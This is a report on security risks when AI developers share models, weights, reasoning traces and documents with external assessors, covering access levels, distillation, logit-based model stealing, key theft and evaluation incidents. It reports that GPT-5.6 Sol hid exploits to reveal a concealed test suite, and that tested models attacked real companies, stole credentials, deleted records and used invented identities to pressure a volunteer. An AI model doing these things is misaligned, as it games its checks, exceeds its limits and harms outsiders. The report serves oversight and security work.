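# Custody and leakage risks when AI developers give models and data to external assessors

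## What developers hand over and to whom

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly let outside organisations, called assessors, test their models for dangerous abilities or audit their safety practices. A serious assessment often needs things that the developer shows to almost nobody else, such as a version of the model without its safety training, or documents on how the company guards its servers. An organisation has custody of such material if it holds the material, or the accounts that control it, and is responsible for what happens to it. The material can leak from each organisation that has custody of it, so every additional custodian adds a risk.

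In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and assessors then lack the information they need. Their study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. They concede that some of the threats they map are hypothetical, and that companies disclose few incidents.

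### The assets

The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable asset. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Developers save snapshots of the model during training, called checkpoints, and assessors often test one of these before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A rival who obtains an unreleased checkpoint, or its outputs, can learn what the company is about to sell. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) accordingly treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential.

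A safeguards-off model is a version with weaker refusal training or weaker classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests and answers. Assessors want it because refusals hide what the model can do. One common variety, the "helpful-only" model, answers any request. It is dangerous even if nobody copies it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious assessor, or anyone who steals the assessor's login, could use it for help with a cyberattack.

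Raw reasoning traces, or chain-of-thought, are the working text a model produces before its answer. Assessors read them for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that has detected a test. A competitor could use them for distillation, which means training a replica on the original model's outputs. Hurel and colleagues list chain-of-thought among the outputs that expose a model to this risk.

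The method used to collect training data is more sensitive than any single document in it. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure would show rivals how a company selects and filters its data, and they found no frontier developer that had gone beyond general descriptions. A leak of user data would hurt people who never agreed to the assessment. Assessors come near this data when their work extends from the model to the company's security. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think it should, and in *Frontier AI Auditing* they want auditors to examine the risk of someone stealing user data as well as the model.

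Developers also hand over documents. Their own evaluation results can contain hazardous detail, such as transcripts that discuss specific pathogens or record a weakness in a safeguard. Security documents describe the developer's defences, including the thresholds that trigger filters and the rules on which employees may access which systems. Some of the knowledge assessors gain is not written down. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

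Assessors also have secrets to protect, chiefly their unpublished tests. If the questions end up in a developer's training data, a later model can score well because it has seen the answers, and the test no longer measures ability. An assessor who runs a test on the developer's servers is sending the questions to that developer. OpenAI offers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it promises not to store what the assessor sends, but the assessor has to take this largely on trust. The model being tested can also gain access to hidden test material. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a concealed test suite. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

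### The assessors

Governments run some of the best-connected assessors. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed between 2023 and 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It also depends on the goodwill of the US government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, then reversed the request, according to an October 2026 Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

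The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI that month, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, so people outside CAISI may also handle these models.

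Outside government, the research organisations that developers most visibly call on are METR and Apollo Research. Apollo specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular, a security firm formerly called Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks.

These organisations are small, but they hold a lot of sensitive information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. A breach of METR that spring might have exposed information about all four rivals.

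Full auditing of AI developers has barely begun. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to press for external audits of AI companies. AVERI is closer to a think tank than to an accountancy firm. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*, "We’re not trying to be the auditors exactly," though the institute does plan pilot audits. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks on a developer's claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they say it does not exist yet. If it develops, auditors will want more governance records and security documents than most assessors see today.

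The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should show that they can handle privileged access before they get any. This is a sound security rule, but the developer usually decides what the minimum is, and an assessor who has not seen the material will find it hard to argue that they need it.

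### How deep the access goes

Assessors classify access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it a little further on chosen examples. White-box access gives a full view of the weights and internals. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine these categories with the amount of information and time the assessor gets.

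| Level | What the assessor gets | A test it allows | A test it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to the model, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and raw reasoning; general facts about training and safeguards | Setting a helpful-only version dangerous tasks, to see what it can do when it does not refuse | Fine-tuning the model to bring out an ability that prompts fail to reach |
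| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses; detailed accounts of the developer's own tests | Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data | Searching the model's full internal activity for signs of sandbagging |
| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus full activations and gradients and direct access to the filters; full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | Searching that internal activity for signs of sandbagging | Checking whether the developer's live monitoring would catch a model that hides misconduct |

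Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text, and gradients show how a small change to any part would alter the result. Even AL3 covers only a model and the papers about it, not the company's running systems. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not establish whether training was merely making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out "requires deep access to internal systems", which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

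The labels do not yet have settled meanings. Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three levels but put raw reasoning traces at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them at AL1. Hurel and colleagues also list weights under AL3, where Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and filters. A contract granting "AL1 access" would therefore need to define the term.

Assessors ask for the deeper levels of access mainly because they worry about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. An assessor who can only sample answers therefore needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word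 or word fragment. An assessor who has them can add up those for each successive word or fragment of the harmful answer and obtain the probability of that exact wording in a single pass.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that behavioural training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can therefore better estimate what a determined misuser could extract.

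Depth of access also affects how an assessor can interpret an ordinary score. METR usually estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An assessor who received only the final scores would not have known that the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating.

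On present evidence, the case for AL2 is stronger than the case for AL3. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "clearly within reach" and think it unlikely to pose significant security risks, and developers have offered parts of it before. They base their view of the risk on literature and expert discussion, since nobody has measured how often such access leads to leaks, and they acknowledge that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. The benefits of AL3 are also extrapolated, in this case from open models, whose weights anyone can download. White-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour in those models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside assessor that had piloted them on a closed one.

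Assessors may have too little time to use richer access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too short to design new tests around richer access even if Anthropic had offered it.

### Where the model sits

An access level determines how much of a model an assessor can see, but not where the model is kept during the assessment. Even white-box work need not involve handing over the weights, because a developer can keep the model on its own machines and send activations and gradients through an interface, or invite the assessor to its offices. Four arrangements are possible.

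In by far the most common arrangement, the assessor queries a remote model through an API, as ordinary software customers do. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most assessors had only the access that any member of the public could get, and that grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Privileged access also tends to be through an API. In June 2026, for example, METR used one to access GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain-of-thought. The assessor does not receive the weights under this arrangement, but still holds login credentials, stored outputs and any accompanying documents.

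The assessor's staff can instead work on the developer's premises or within its internal systems. This is uncommon, though METR drew on a recent exercise of this kind at Anthropic for its Frontier Risk Report and hopes to arrange similar ones elsewhere.

A more technical option is for the assessor to send its test to a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only an agreed result comes out. Enclaves for this purpose are at the pilot stage, and Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before they can be relied on at scale.

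Finally, the assessor can receive a copy of the weights and run it on its own machines. Developers of closed frontier models appear to rarely hand over weights without encryption or hardware that stops the recipient from reading the file. Nobody has published a count, so this inference is based on how little white-box access of any kind assessors report. Government work is the most likely exception. CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement gives no detail on where the weights are held during these tests.

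In the best-known case of copies going to outsiders, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Two US senators later complained that Meta had not restricted access to the underlying model.

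## How copies, outputs and internal signals leak a model

A leak of the weight file, as happened with LLaMA, exposes a model most completely. A rival can also get much of a model's value by training on its answers, collecting the intermediate values it computes to produce them, or learning how the developer built it. Assessors encounter all four kinds of information, and a safeguard that works well for one can be useless for another.

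### Copied weight files

LLaMA was on BitTorrent within days of Meta's announcement. In a June 2023 letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API, or a sandbox on its own machines. The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak, but they did not say who was responsible. Hurel and colleagues class the case as accidental exposure. That may describe Meta's part, but someone had to put the file on BitTorrent deliberately.

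A year later, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper hardware. Mistral had also added a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy, which may help to trace a leak but cannot bring the file back. The model was still online when VentureBeat published its story, and another user had already made an unquantised version.

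Neither recipient was an assessor under contract to test the model, and neither model was a closely guarded secret. Mensch described Mistral's model as an old one that the company had distributed "quite openly". The two cases show that an approved recipient, or one of its employees, can still pass on a file, but not how often a few carefully vetted assessors would leak a closed model. None of the examples that Hurel and colleagues give for their risk categories involves an assessor leaking closed frontier weights. That is only weak reassurance, because companies disclose few incidents and few assessors seem to have held such weights.

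The time a thief needs to copy a model over a network is the file's size divided by the transfer rate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a link of 10 gigabits per second moves 1.25 gigabytes per second and can copy the whole file in 800 seconds.

| Outgoing rate | Time to move 1 TB |
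|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 megabyte (MB) a second | 11.6 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |

A developer can slow the theft of a model by capping egress, the total data that leaves a protected environment. At 1 GB a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy the model, which would probably be out of date by then.

The cap gives less protection to smaller files. Quantising the trillion-parameter model to four bits per weight would halve both its size and the transfer time. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each, so it could have passed through the same cap in about four months. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out of the building on a portable drive. If the assessor already has a copy on its own machines, only the assessor's controls protect that copy.

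### More holders, more risk

Each organisation that holds a copy of the model adds to the chance of a leak. If each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of leaking the model in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, if *p* is 1 per cent, ten holders have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, chance of at least one leak in a year, and about a 39.5 per cent chance if all ten keep their copies for five years.

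In practice, holders are not independent. Several may rent servers from the same cloud company or run the same software, so one flaw can expose them all. This makes simultaneous leaks more likely, but it does not by itself make a first leak more likely. If each of ten holders has a 1 per cent risk per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak ranges from 1 per cent, if all ten always fail together, to 10 per cent, if no two ever fail in the same year. The chance for independent holders is close to the top of that range.

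Each holder's risk depends on what the others do, because a determined thief who fails at one organisation can try the next and will look for the weakest. Suppose nine holders each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the model and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one leaks is 5.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the tenth. Removing four of the careful holders would only lower this to about 5.5 per cent. A developer in this position should improve the weakest holder's security, or not send it the weights, before worrying about the number of holders.

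### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without ever obtaining the file. Distillation needs only the model's outputs, so the security around the weights does not prevent it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that works on national security, describes four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one. The developer of the weaker model can ask the stronger one to:

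- write new training examples;
- set out its reasoning step by step, for the weaker model to imitate;
- remove errors and duplicates from a dataset;
- grade the weaker model's attempts at a task, so that it learns from the grades.

Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but they object when others distil their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later named six Chinese companies in *China-Based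 Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

It is harder to establish how much the companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good answers. CNAS argues that even if the three companies had shared the tokens equally, each share would have been larger than that by "orders of magnitude".

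That is an overstatement. An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, and the shares were far from equal. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, those exchanges total roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. CNAS does acknowledge that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and using data that the Chinese companies have not released.

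An ordinary assessment produces far less text than these campaigns. Ten thousand test runs of the same average length would come to about 0.06 per cent of the three companies' total. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much computing power it has for training. Judged by the number of outputs, an assessor's archive would be of little use to a copier.

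The archive may still contain material that customers cannot get, especially raw reasoning traces, which the Forum calls a prime target. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact reasoning traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries (OpenAI, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, described in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

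Developers have become much better at keeping this material from customers. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that distillers harvested around 90 to 99 per cent less data.

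These improvements could make assessors more attractive targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, begun by early July 2026, whose operators obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without needing to break into a database. If that approach stops working, stealing stored traces from an organisation that already has them becomes a better option. METR, for example, has received raw chains of thought from four leading developers.

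Defences against distillation can also interfere with legitimate testing. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts that concentrate on a few abilities, and many capability tests fit that pattern. The three US agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) describes one way to do this, which changes the probabilities from which a model picks its next token so that its reasoning traces are much less useful for training another model but the model itself still performs well.

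If a developer mistakes an assessor for a distiller, the assessor might therefore study altered reasoning without knowing it. Developers can avoid this by giving assessors identified accounts that are exempt from such measures. They need to vet applicants carefully, since Anthropic found that security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

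A distilled copy creates a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Forum warns that someone who distills a model may reproduce its core abilities without its safety measures. Outputs from a model with its safeguards off would probably increase this risk, because they include answers that the public version refuses to give.

### Output probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Assessors want these numbers partly because having them reduces the need for repeated sampling. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) also notes that some standard measures require them, such as the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a model assigns with the actual outcomes.

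Developers have a reason to withhold them, which comes from the structure of the model's last layer. This layer takes a list of *d* numbers, the hidden vector **h**, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to produce *V* logits, one for each token in the vocabulary:

**z** = *W***h**

*V* is usually much larger than *d*. Each list of logits has *V* entries, but all the lists the model can produce lie in a space of only *d* dimensions. Someone who collects enough lists can count the independent directions and so learn *d*, the hidden dimension, which indicates how wide the network is. They can also use these lists to recover *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Collecting more output wouldn't determine that change, because for any invertible matrix *A*, the pair *WA* and *A*⁻¹**h** gives exactly the same logits as *W* and **h**.

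In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary API access was enough to extract part of a commercial model. For less than $20, they extracted the entire last-layer matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the exact hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its full last-layer matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries.

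The attack revealed a design detail and one layer, far less than a working copy. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 10,000, the last-layer matrix would contain a billion numbers, or 0.1 per cent of the weights. The result is also from early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how much a current API reveals.

A developer can limit this kind of leak and still give assessors much of what they need. For example, an assessor can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probability of each token in it, without seeing scores for the whole vocabulary. Returning only those token probabilities reveals far less per query. An attacker may still be able to reconstruct full lists of scores by combining results from many queries, so the developer should also limit the number of queries.

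### Activations and gradients

Activations are a much larger stream of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte values per token. Recording them all takes 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 2 MB, per token. A million tokens, which is only 100 test runs of 10,000 tokens each, would produce 2 TB, twice the size of the trillion-parameter weight file.

A simple cap on egress cannot both let an assessor take away activations in bulk and keep the weights from being stolen. A limit of 1 GB a day lets out some 250 million tokens of plain text (at about four bytes per token), which is plenty for most tests, but the full activations for only 500 tokens. If the developer raises the limit so that the assessor can take away 2 TB, a thief could send out the weights twice over. Weights and activations are both long lists of numbers, so they are hard to tell apart by the volume and format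 of the traffic alone.

A full gradient contains one number for each of the model's weights, so it can be as large as the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, one full gradient stored at one byte per number takes up a terabyte.

A better approach is to run the analysis next to the model and export only the result. An assessor looking for sandbagging might use a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and returns a score. If the assessor exports only one two-byte score per token, a million tokens produce 2 MB instead of 2 TB, and a tight cap on exports becomes practical again.

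Under this arrangement, the developer has to make sure that the scores from the assessor's program don't contain other, hidden information. Secure enclaves need limits on their output for the same reason. The assessor has to decide in advance what to measure, and so loses some of the freedom to explore that makes white-box access valuable.

It is less certain how much of a model someone could rebuild from genuine activations. A full record shows what went into each layer and what came out, so it should give a copier much more to work with than text alone. Bucknall and colleagues write only that developers have a reason to keep activations private "to the extent that" people can use them to extract or reconstruct the model. The problem with the cap exists either way, because it comes from the size of the data, not its content.

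### Know-how

A rival can also rebuild a model's abilities if it learns enough about how the developer trained it. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction and say the relevant knowledge includes training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques. Their example involves an insider rather than an assessor. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Hurel and colleagues say the available details do not show whether the alleged theft led anyone to replicate a model.

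Such knowledge can save a great deal of computation. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, to which new architectures contribute, halves the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a company that acquired eight months of a rival's progress could reach the same performance with half the computation. This helps explain why developers publish so little about their designs. OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 technical report and cited "the competitive landscape".

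Charnock and colleagues warned that assessors could pass on knowledge of this kind without meaning to. For example, an assessor who learns that one developer abandoned an expensive training step because it made no difference might ask staff at the next company why they still use it. That question alone could save them months of work, and it would fit in a hundred bytes, so no egress limit would block it.

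The risk is greatest with the documents and interviews that accompany deeper access. An auditor who reads internal reports and questions engineers may learn a lot about how the developer made the model, while someone who only sends it prompts learns little. The developer can later revoke the auditor's account and ask for the documents back, but the auditor still has the knowledge gained from them.

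An assessor can reduce the risk by assigning different staff to competing developers, or by making staff wait before they move from one developer to another. Both are difficult for small organisations with few specialists. Strict separation would also make it harder to compare companies. METR, for example, could write its Frontier Risk Report only because it had inside access to four of them.

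## How accounts, contractors and test environments fail

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still lose control of who uses the model or what it does during a test. Both happened in 2026, at assessors and at other companies that AI developers rely on.

Failures often start with a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies an account to a remote model. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the account holder's expense until someone cancels the key.

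### Stolen keys

METR (2026) gives the fullest account of such a theft at an assessor. METR had two security incidents in spring 2026, around the time of its report on four leading developers.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put a login on the server, but a flaw in the software, which an AI had largely written, silently switched it off. The server stayed open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, took a key to METR's account for publicly available models, and used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks.

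METR was slow to notice, partly because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, so it had no bill to check. At the time, it also could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, which are common in tests of unreleased models. When they realised the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the server, replaced the credentials stored there and told the developer. METR has since tightened its rules on personal devices and added spending alerts where it can.

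The attacker did not reach any unreleased models. METR keeps the keys to those models, to models with safeguards turned off, and to hidden reasoning traces behind information barriers. The researcher had no access to anything behind the barriers, so the stolen key did not give the attacker access either.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. In the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way to query its unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service in passing, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any data. During its initial response, METR had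 shut the service down and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR calls both incidents near-misses and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. An outside security firm confirmed METR's findings on the March theft. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes based on their feedback. It has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a head of security.

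Thieves can also get keys from the makers of evaluation software. These vendors are not assessors, but their products need keys to send test questions to a model or to have one model grade another. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an intrusion at Comet, whose Opik platform lets companies test and monitor their AI applications. Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account that could still open a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. A flaw in Opik's settings then let the intruder obtain 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

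The inactive account had no administrator rights and could not open customers' workspaces. Comet had presumably thought it harmless or overlooked it. An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet. After checking its access logs, Comet concluded that the intruder had not accessed any customer's data, account or keys. It cancelled the stolen keys, removed the old account from every workspace, looked for other inactive members and corrected the flaw. It also added monitoring for the kinds of activity it had missed.

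Hackers entered one of the cloud accounts of Braintrust, another evaluation platform, and compromised AI providers' keys stored with the company, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day, urging them to replace their keys.

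An assessor that stores a developer's key on such a platform adds another custodian, possibly without the developer's knowledge. An assessor that runs the software on its own servers avoids adding that custodian but is responsible for securing the software. Brinsa points out that the standard installation of open-source Opik has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network has full control.

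### The contractor and the restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally because it was so good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it (relayed in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

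One member of the group reportedly worked as a contractor for Anthropic and so already had some legitimate access. The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training. If this account is right, the contractor's access and the information from Mercor were each of limited use alone, but combining them gave the group access to a restricted model.

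Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The other details come only from Bloomberg, which reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story appeared. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the vendor was an assessor, but an assessor's staff and contractors hold similar accounts and could misuse them in the same way.

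David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The number of people matters as well as the number of organisations. If 2,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Lindner also inferred that China must already have had access to the model, but he offered no evidence.

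The Mercor breach may have started at another supplier. A forum post, *The Mythos breach has no AI in it*, traces it to LiteLLM, a free software component that many AI developers use. According to the post, attackers stole credentials from the project and published tampered versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. A forum post is weak evidence for such a long chain of events.

A later attack through LiteLLM is better documented. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. It removed the file but did not cancel the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and distribute a version that stole users' credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within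 four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud logins could reach.

### Irregular's accidental internet connection

In the cases so far, outsiders misused someone's access. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models had attacked outsiders during tests run by assessors.

These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test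 environments run by Irregular.

Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. But there was an open connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so Claude did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. The models kept their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

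In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after it concluded the target was real.

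Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks.

In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Its original search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that staff found only while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked.

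Irregular was also testing other developers' models. On 29 July, it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same way, and that one had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta also disclosed a case. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson traced it to the issue Anthropic had reported.

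Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario. The company had checked that the fictional name did not belong to a real business, but it missed a little-known domain. Anthropic's account does not quite fit this, because it describes three different scenarios in the three incidents it found in July. The open connection explains all three incidents, including the attacks by Opus 4.7, which are the only ones the choice of name explains.

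Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe practice, including when such tests should have internet access. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them after setting new conditions for its testing partners.

### UK AISI's deliberate connection

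UK AISI discovered its own incident in the same week, but it had connected its models to the internet on purpose. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted them to download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice.

UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, and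 no agent tried to break into UK AISI's own systems.

The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The agents had already been active for about three days because UK AISI was monitoring its network in general, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert.

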